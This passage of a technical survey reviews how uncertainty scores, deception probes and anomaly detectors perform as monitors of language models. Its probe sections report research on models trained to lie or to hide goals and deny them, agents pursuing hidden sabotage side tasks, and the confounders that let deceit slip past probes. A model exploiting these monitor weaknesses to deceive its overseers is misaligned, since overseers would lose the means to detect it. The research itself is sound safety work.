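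Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason when the model answers again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The researchers tested six open models of that time on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions from Google searches, and arithmetic. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

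Grouping can go wrong even when every answer is correct. When the researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date of 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The method put them in different groups and reported uncertainty. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes some later methods that measure how similar answers are instead of deciding whether they match. This should make the result less sensitive to a single borderline judgement.

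Long answers need extra steps, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. For biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions.

### How well does it work in later tests?

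*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated semantic entropy and raw probability on three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy usually did better, but its advantage depended on the model and the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC for prompts with no solved examples and for prompts with five.

| Model | Solved examples | Perplexity of the answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
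| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.570 | 0.712 |
| Mistral 7B | Five | 0.645 | 0.732 |

With five examples, perplexity slightly outperformed semantic entropy for Llama. A likely reason is that the examples fix the form of the answer, so probability is split among fewer phrasings. If so, perplexity is a reasonable choice for short answers in a fixed format, where it also avoids generating ten more answers. The examples helped perplexity for Mistral too, but semantic entropy still performed much better.

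The way researchers label answers as right or wrong can matter more than the choice of detector. Many earlier studies counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer. Under that rule, perplexity scored 0.852 as a detector for Mistral on questions from Google searches. When a language model judged correctness instead, the score fell to 0.584. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.836 to 0.729. In a sample of 200 answers, the language model's labels agreed with human judgements much more closely than word overlap did.

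*The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple measures of an answer's length could match or beat semantic entropy at detecting errors. Some benchmarks make this almost inevitable. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that in HaluEval QA, a widely used collection, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. A classifier given only six features of an answer's wording, and not the question, reached an AUROC of 0.973 there. Sequence probability falls as answers get longer, so it could also do well on those answers without detecting whether they are true.

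*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, tested 16 detectors, including perplexity and semantic entropy, on 17 datasets covering tasks including question answering, summarization, program code, mathematics and tool use. No detector worked well everywhere, and performance depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Access to a model's internal activations raised the best achievable results but did not reliably improve detection. Collecting the evidence, for example by sampling more answers, often took most of the computation.

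Newer detectors tend to use semantic entropy as one input among several. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, such as how stable an answer is when the question is paraphrased. On its developers' own benchmark, the best run reached an AUROC of 0.825, while semantic entropy alone reached 0.595, far below its result in the 2024 study. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities from the answers already sampled to compute semantic entropy, because the two signals fail on different questions. If all the samples have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, but the token probabilities may still be low. Combining the signals helps less when the samples agree and their token probabilities are high, and according to the paper, hallucinations of this kind remain hard to identify.

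### The "surprisingly likely" score

Another way to correct raw probability is to compare it with how probable the answer would be without the question. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scores a response r to a question q as

score(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The denominator is the probability of the answer after a bare question mark. The logarithm of the score is the answer's surprisal after the question mark minus its surprisal after the question, so it measures how many bits of surprisal the question removes.

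Goel gives the example of asking a model which city the Dutch government is based in. Suppose the model gives Amsterdam a probability of 40% and The Hague, the correct answer, 30%. When the prompt is only a question mark, it gives Amsterdam 0.5% and The Hague 0.05%. The question makes Amsterdam 80 times as probable and The Hague 600 times as probable, so the score favours The Hague. The idea comes from methods for questioning crowds that reward people for answers that turn out to be more common than expected.

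Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people would get wrong by giving a popular answer. The table shows how often each rule picked a true answer from the list.

| Model | Highest sequence probability | Highest average log-probability | Highest "surprisingly likely" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
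| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain over sequence probability is 24 points, for LLaMA-2 7B. (Goel's text attributes the largest gain to the 70B model, but the figures for that model show a gain of 21 points.) Averaging over tokens provides 20 of those 24 points. Across the LLaMA-2 models, the new score beats a plain average by only four to seven points.

The gain for LLaMA-2 7B is also a net figure, since the score corrected 313 answers that sequence probability had got wrong but introduced errors in 120 that had been right. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions that make it easy to confuse one person with another, and fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. In many of the categories that got worse, the correct reply is "I have no comment". That reply fits almost any question, so no particular question raises its probability much.

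TruthfulQA may favour this kind of score because it pairs popular falsehoods with less familiar truths, so a rule that only avoids common phrases can do well on it. Goel also tried choosing the answer with the lowest baseline probability from a shortlist of the most probable answers. Widening that shortlist could improve the results further, although a wide enough shortlist makes the question almost irrelevant. But the score itself also helped on a test of story endings, where it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 70B from 77% to 85%, so its gains do not come only from the design of TruthfulQA.

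Later work found other weaknesses in the benchmark. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model shown all the options at once can beat chance by avoiding options that paraphrase one another. Goel scored each answer separately, so this shortcut cannot explain the gains, but differences in wording might explain some of them. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier on six features of wording and tested it on the newer version of the benchmark, which pairs one true answer with one false one. It told true from false answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. The strongest clue was negation, which opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones, according to the project page of *Judging by the Cover*. The researchers removed pairs until the classifier did little better than chance, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. Repeating Goel's test on those 476 would show how much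 of the gain depends on wording.

Holtzman and colleagues had already used almost the same ratio to correct for competition between phrasings, with a short phrase such as "because" in place of the question mark. Their ratio gave the best or joint best results on most of their datasets. But on HellaSwag with the largest GPT-3, it scored 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for a plain average. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the ratio helps when a model does not see the options, but generally lowers accuracy for models that benefit from seeing them. They expected it to become less useful as instruction-tuned models became more common.

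All these tests used the ratio to choose between options for a single question. A monitor would have to apply one threshold across different questions, which is harder. A long, specific answer can get a very high ratio even if it is false, because many of its words are improbable without the question.

### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. The answer's surprisal is only 0.07 bits, and the semantic entropy is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.72 bits in the earlier example, where the model was usually right. By both measures, this error looks more trustworthy than the correct answer in that example. The baseline may not help either. If the wrong answer has a probability of 1% after a bare question mark, the question makes it 95 times as probable, which counts in its favour.

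Farquhar and colleagues' method is not meant to detect errors that a model makes consistently. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or it may make the same reasoning mistake each time. In either case, sampling more answers only repeats the error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common this is. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The table covers one of the question sets, GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options. It treats the most frequent answer as the model's answer. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

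| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agree | Share of all errors with such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 42% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 71% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement lowered the chance of an error only from 52% to 48%. A monitor that raised an alarm when agreement fell below 80% would miss about 71% of this model's errors. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than the smaller mini model but repeated its answers more often, with average agreement of 89% versus 82%. Part of this agreement came from the options' position in the list rather than their content.

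The participants did not record the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than mini did, although both were right on 48% of the questions. An exploratory check on three Claude models from Anthropic, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since it correlated positively with correctness for every model and test (0.20 to 0.59). The correlation was generally higher on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

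One possible cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The calibration results for base and tuned models suggest that this training can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. Ding considers this explanation consistent with the data but did not test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the training. Telling the mini model to reason in steps made its agreement a better guide to correctness. But prompting a model to reason in steps is different from training it to reason at length, so this result doesn't establish how well agreement works for models trained that way.

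Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If 15 models were each right on 80% of questions and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes. The paper therefore recommends better individual models, or answers that draw on outside sources, instead of a vote.

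## Do deception probes react to lying or to unlikely text?

Some deception probes react to unlikely text, but more of them react to disobedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of probe on three models, 27 probes in all. When lies were the probable answers, 6 of the 27 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they usually rated the lie as more honest than the truth. When lies were the obedient answers, 19 had an AUROC below 0.5. Probes do much better when their training data separate truth from likelihood and obedience, but even a perfect truth probe would not detect every kind of deceit.

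### How a probe learns the wrong thing

A model's activations at one token form a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(honest | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that honest examples get high probabilities and dishonest examples get low ones. A simpler method, mass-mean probing, sets the weights to the average activations on true statements minus the average on false ones. Both methods need labelled examples of each kind, whereas the anomaly detectors that use activations learn only from normal inputs.

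The labels do not tell the probe which property to look for. Suppose the activations contain one number for truth, which is 1 or −1, and one for likelihood, which is 3 for probable text and −3 for improbable text. If every true statement in the training data is also probable, the examples are at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A probe could separate them perfectly using either number alone. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights uses both, in the proportion 1 to 3, because likelihood varies more. A true but improbable statement then scores

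1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8

and a false but probable one scores 8. The probe is right on all its training examples and wrong whenever truth and likelihood disagree.

Likelihood is a confounder here, meaning a property that accompanies truth in the training data but is not truth. Other confounders can mislead a probe in the same way, and a probe that does track truth may still not track deceit. Each case leads to different errors:

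| What the probe tracks | Harmless text it would flag | Deceit it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | True answers that are improbable in their context | Lies that the context makes probable |
| Obedience | True answers that break an instruction | Lies told on instruction |
| Truth | Fiction, and role-play that a user asked for | Misleading answers that are literally true |

On ordinary test data, where true answers are also probable and obedient, all three probes could get excellent scores.

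### A probe trained only on likelihood

Marks and Tegmark built a control set to test how well a probe could do using likelihood alone. They had a LLaMA model write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The passages included advertising for market research and questions about programming, and the choice of ending did not make them true or false. A probe that learns to tell the two endings apart therefore learns likelihood, or something close to it.

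These probes were accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, where truth and log probability correlated at 0.95. They did worse than chance on sets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones, such as sets of statements containing "not". Probes trained on true and false statements did better on average across the test sets, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

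A particular truth probe may still rely partly on likelihood. For example, in the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. But a likelihood probe also does well on those statements, so this result alone cannot show which property the probes used. Negated statements are a better test. Training on statements about cities together with their negations made probes more accurate on negated statements about Spanish words.

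The layer matters too. In the early layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one that separated their negated versions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, which is the same with or without "not". The two directions eventually aligned in later layers, which would fit a more general representation of truth.

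Marks and Tegmark also added probe directions to the activations to test whether this would make the model label false statements about Spanish words as true. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning the model treated the false statements like true ones. In the largest model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81, and a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68. The likelihood direction may have worked this well because likelihood follows truth so closely in these statements. When they tried to make true statements look false instead, the scores were 0.95 and 0.27, respectively.

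All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

### Three tests for confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting lies or deception, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat. Each of their three tests makes the false answer look good on one confounder.

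The likelihood test is a quiz that rewards wrong answers. Each round asks something simple, such as whether 7 is a prime number, and states the correct answer. A wrong reply earns one point and a correct reply earns none. The conversation contains 16 finished rounds, nearly all with wrong replies, so the model expects another wrong reply in round 17. The researchers inserted a correct or a wrong reply there and recorded the probe's score for each. The wrong reply was more likely in all 100 pairs, with a mean log-likelihood of −0.001 compared with −4.383 for the correct one. (A value of 0 would mean that the model was certain.)

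In the persona belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. The instructions allow the reply to agree or disagree with her belief, so a false answer that matches it follows the instructions no better than the true one.

The compliance test puts truth in conflict with following instructions. The instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The correct answer appears in round brackets, as "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, as "[11]".

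The table shows the AUROC of the earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that tracks truth should score close to 1, and one that tracks only the confounder should score close to 0.

| What the probe learned to tell apart | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
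| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive replies, read after "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
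| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Only the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored below 0.5 on the likelihood test. Its training data pairs the same true statements with both instructions. A true statement is probably less likely after an instruction to be dishonest, so likelihood could help the probe distinguish the two instructions. Five other probes scored between 0.588 and 0.791, which suggests that likelihood distorted their scores without fully determining them.

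The results for the two Gemma models, from Google, were similar overall. This table counts the probes with an AUROC below 0.5, out of nine for each model:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Total of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Persona belief | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Compliance | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

Likelihood could contribute to the failures on the compliance test, because a reply in the wrong kind of brackets is probably also unlikely. But it cannot be the main cause for the three Llama probes that scored at least 0.98 on the likelihood test and at most 0.141 on the compliance test. Obedience, or something related to it, must have caused those three to fail.

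The likelihood test may also be too easy. The correct answer appears just before each reply, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the reply contradicts it. If some probes did this, more of them might react to likelihood in conversations where nobody has stated the correct answer.

Probes trained the same way can also pick up different confounders in different models. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict given information scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for every new model.

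### Role-play reverses several cues at once

Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 replies to 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each of the three models answered every question twice, once truthfully as an ordinary assistant and once falsely as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers count the false answers as lies because those answers contradict what the assistant says when it has no reason to lie.

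Seven of the nine earlier probes seemed to work here. Six had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.95 on Llama, while the seventh, trained on plain true and false statements, barely worked, at 0.628. But a probe could tell the answers apart just by recognising the instruction to play a character. Likelihood would also help, since the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs.

To remove these cues, the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. The false answer was now the one that followed the instruction, and it was usually more likely than the true one. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The probe trained on true and false chat replies hardly changed (0.899 to 0.885), and neither did the one trained on replies that repeat or contradict given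 information (0.906 to 0.901).

The presence of text the model would not have written is not enough to explain why the probes failed. The model would not have written the true answer in character, but it also would not have written the false answer under the ordinary assistant instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after that instruction, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

With Gemma 4, the same probe passed all three confounder tests with scores of at least 0.99, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction. Some other confounder must be affecting the probe, and nobody has identified it. Context alone can change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the output of truth probes often changed when unrelated sentences or random characters were placed before a statement,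 although neither has any bearing on whether the statement is true.

### Honest examples cannot show what a probe tracks

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show one way a probe can end up reversed, but it does not test whether this explains the failures other researchers found. In the game, the model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one.

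| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A developer who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies gives it exactly the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. The two probes are therefore identical. With rivals the two properties are opposites, so for any such probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

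Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma 2 model for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies and tested on those with rivals had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000.

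The game does not show whether the reversed probe tracked obedience or likelihood. The trained model almost always gave the prescribed answer, so the obedient answer was also the likely one.

Training only on allies does not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value. For these models, probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another experiment, two probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986. A developer therefore cannot tell from good results on honest examples which of the two probes they have.

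The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for part of its advantage. The prompt stated the secret value, so the probe might have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups still reached 1.000, but only in later layers. That version also used a model that was instructed to deceive rather than rewarded for it.

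Even if a probe can find the truth in a model's activations, that does not show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the better probe's direction to the trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### Training data that separates truth from likelihood

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of the training examples are affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "no" and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers to each question, with the correct one labeled as honest. The wrong answer gets more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so the correct answer is unlikely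 as well as disobedient.

The new probe scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests with Llama, partly because its training data deliberately include the same kinds of conflict. The role-play results are more informative, since the probe never saw a character during training. When both answers followed the character's instruction, it scored 0.976 with Llama, 0.900 with Gemma 3 and 0.988 with Gemma 4. It was weakest on fictional characters, scoring as low as 0.693 when Gemma 3 played a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. The researchers suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds in so much detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

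Much of the gain on role-play came from reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, rather than at the last token of the statement, where the original truth probe read them. Moving the original probe to that marker raised its score with Llama from 0.607 to 0.898 when both answers followed the character's instruction. The questions with wrong-answer instructions had a smaller effect on role-play, but they raised the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000.

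Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried a much larger and more varied training set. It contains 163,016 conversations, half of them with a statement that the model should know to be false. In about three quarters of the conversations, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" comes at the end. The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up:

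| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

The word "yes" is therefore honest in some conversations and deceptive in others, and a deceptive conversation can end with an honest reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the length of the conversations. Where a model had written the lies, they added replies that it had not written, so that the probe could not rely on whether the model wrote the text. This should also weaken likelihood as a cue, because models usually give their own text a high probability.

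They tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal task and a hidden side task, such as sabotage. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The probes' best AUROC was 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 0.980 on BashArena, while the best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes also take far less computation than those monitors, which are themselves large language models. Adding training data kept improving the results up to the full training set.

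These results look much better than those of von Klinski and colleagues, but they come from different probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data, read several layers at once and asked a follow-up question. Their results also give some evidence that obedience was not a confounder, because the agents were following an instruction when they worked on the side task. A probe that treated obedience as honesty would probably have missed many of those actions.

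Likelihood is harder to rule out as an explanation in another of their tests, which used eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another, so nobody could identify the lies from the words alone. The probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. The researchers also asked each version whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to reply "no" instead of "yes". This likelihood score had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probes' median of 0.908, so the probes might be detecting the same tendency to admit the lie. In the tests with agents, the best probes caught more of the side-task actions than the likelihood score did, which suggests that they used additional information there.

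Deceptive examples are hard to collect if a model rarely deceives, or if nobody has caught it yet. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for dishonesty with only one to ten dishonest examples. Using hundreds of honest examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.055. But if the model is also obedient in every honest example, adding more of them cannot separate truth from obedience, so the few dishonest examples have to.

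### A probe for truth is not a probe for deceit

A character in a novel can say something false without anyone being deceived. Natarajan and colleagues found that their default probe, which learns to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They also cite earlier work that found false alarms on fiction and role-play. Fiction is less predictable than simple facts, which could contribute to these false alarms, but the difference between writing fiction and recalling facts could also contribute.

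Whether an alarm on role-play is false depends on what the monitor is for. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a role-played flat-earther's claims because they could mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making them. Natarajan and colleagues think developers would rather separate harmless role-play from dangerous deception, which would make the same alarm false.

The default probe can also flag truthful answers as deceptive. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model truthfully confirms it. The default probe flagged this answer, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. The researchers suggest that the default probe reacts when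 the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, which resembles the failures on the compliance test.

This led them to ask whether each kind of deception needs its own probe. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffs, evasion, hoaxes and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default probe for every dataset | 0.689 |
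| Best single probe for every dataset | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 probes for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because the best of 16 results on the test data is partly due to luck. To check how much of the gain was real, the researchers chose a probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases. Choosing a probe for a known threat therefore seems to help, but an operator would have to know which kind of deception to expect.

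The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that a probe detects whatever its instructions had in common. When Jayabahu inserted replies that revealed nothing about the secret value, and so were not lies, probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

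The activations contain the information needed to separate honest from deceptive replies in each of these datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of a dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is finding training data that produce a probe that works in situations nobody has labelled yet.

Researchers have also used truth probes to study whether a model believes what it says in a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores of false claims from the character's time by only 0.05. In a model that other training had made broadly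 harmful, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. After they prompted the model to play a character, false claims that the character would have believed kept higher probe scores than other false claims, for all 15 characters. But a claim that Darwin believed is also more likely to appear in a conversation with Darwin, so likelihood could also explain the scores.

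Even a probe that tracked belief perfectly would miss deception that involves no false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues limit their probes to statements the model believes to be false, and do not try to detect true but misleading ones. If the Boeing spokesperson had avoided the question by listing real safety awards, every statement in the answer would have been true.

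## What should surprise be compared with?

Monitors can avoid some mistakes by comparing surprisal with its expected value, but no single comparison suits every attack or anomaly. For example, subtracting entropy removes false alarms caused by random digits, and subtracting compressed file size stops an image detector from treating simple pictures as normal. Conditioned signals like these fail when attacks and anomalies differ from the expected value no more than normal inputs do.

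### The entropy at each token

A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 6.64 bits in any context. If the model assigns 1% to each of 100 tokens, the entropy is also 6.64 bits, so whichever token occurs has no excess surprisal. If the model assigns 99% to one token and 1% to another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the surprisal of the 1% token exceeds it by about 6.6 bits. A monitor that subtracts entropy from surprisal would therefore flag the 1% token in the second case but not in the first.

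A forum post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, applied this idea to adversarial suffixes, with GPT-2 as the reference model. Its score is

S₂ = (surprisal − entropy) / log |V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens, a score of 1 means 15.6 bits more than expected. The post plots the scores of tokens in harmful requests and in the suffixes that follow them. These are typical values, with entropy and surprisal also divided by log |V|:

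| | Request | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surprisal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| S₂ | −0.2 | 0.5 |

(The rows do not subtract exactly because each comes from a separate plot.) Subtracting entropy widens the gap between request and suffix from 0.5 to 0.7, an increase of about 3 bits per token. The post gives no false positive rate, and its examples of normal text in this comparison are plainly worded requests, so it does not show how the score behaves on pasted code, spelling mistakes or other languages. It calls for validation on other models and contexts.

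The score should help with random digits in an invoice number, because the model spreads its probability over many possible digits there. It should help much less with spelling mistakes. After the first letters of a common word, the model gives nearly all its probability to the rest of that word, so a typing error has a large excess. The entropy also comes from the same model as the surprisal, so if the model gives high probability to the wrong text in an unfamiliar file format, correct text in that format will have a large excess too.

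### A second model's predictions

Detectors of machine-written text flag text that is too predictable, but what counts as too predictable depends on the prompt, which they usually don't have. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, an answer containing both words is improbable, so its raw perplexity is high and suggests a human author.

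Their method, Binoculars, divides the text's average surprisal by an estimate of how surprising a machine's text would be in the same place:

B = average surprisal under M₁ / average of −Σ p₁(w) log p₂(w)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the next-token probabilities from two similar models, M₁ and M₂, and the sum runs over the vocabulary at each position. The exponential of the denominator is the cross-perplexity. If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy, so Binoculars would compare surprisal with entropy by division instead of subtraction.

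The capybara text has an average surprisal of 2.20, well above the mean for both human and machine writing. But its Binoculars score of 0.73 implies an expected surprisal of about 3.0, so the text is less surprising than expected for its odd subject. The score is below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classifies the text as machine-written.

Binoculars detected more than 90% of machine-written samples across news, creative writing and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Hans and colleagues also found that a detector's AUROC is often a poor guide to its detection rate when the false positive rate is below 1%.

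The score measures whether a similar language model could have written the text. A human-written passage that the models have memorised may also fit that description, so Hans and colleagues examined such texts separately. They did the same for writing by non-native speakers, because earlier work had found that commercial detectors wrongly attributed 48% to 76% of non-native speakers' English test essays to machines. Machine authorship is not a sign of harm, so a safety monitor could not use the score without changes.

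### Background and complexity

Image detectors can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute such errors to the background, such as the number of black pixels around a handwritten digit. They train one model on the normal data and a background model on randomly altered copies of the same data. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods.

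*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the method by splitting each input into a background B and a foreground F:

log [p(x) / p₀(x)] = log [p(B) / p₀(B)] + log [p(F) / p₀(F)]

where p is the model of the normal data and p₀ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, the first term on the right is zero and only the foreground counts. Suppose the normal data are pictures of clothing and the surprisals are as follows:

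| | Surprisal, normal model | Surprisal, background model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture of clothing | 1,800 bits | 2,100 bits | +300 bits |
| Handwritten digit | 800 bits | 750 bits | −50 bits |

The clothing looks more anomalous than the digit under raw surprisal, while the ratio correctly identifies the digit as the anomaly. Ren and colleagues report significant improvements on images and genetic sequences. But the random alterations must destroy the foreground and leave the background statistics intact, and someone has to choose their strength.

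Serrà and colleagues avoid training a background model by using an ordinary compression program in its place:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

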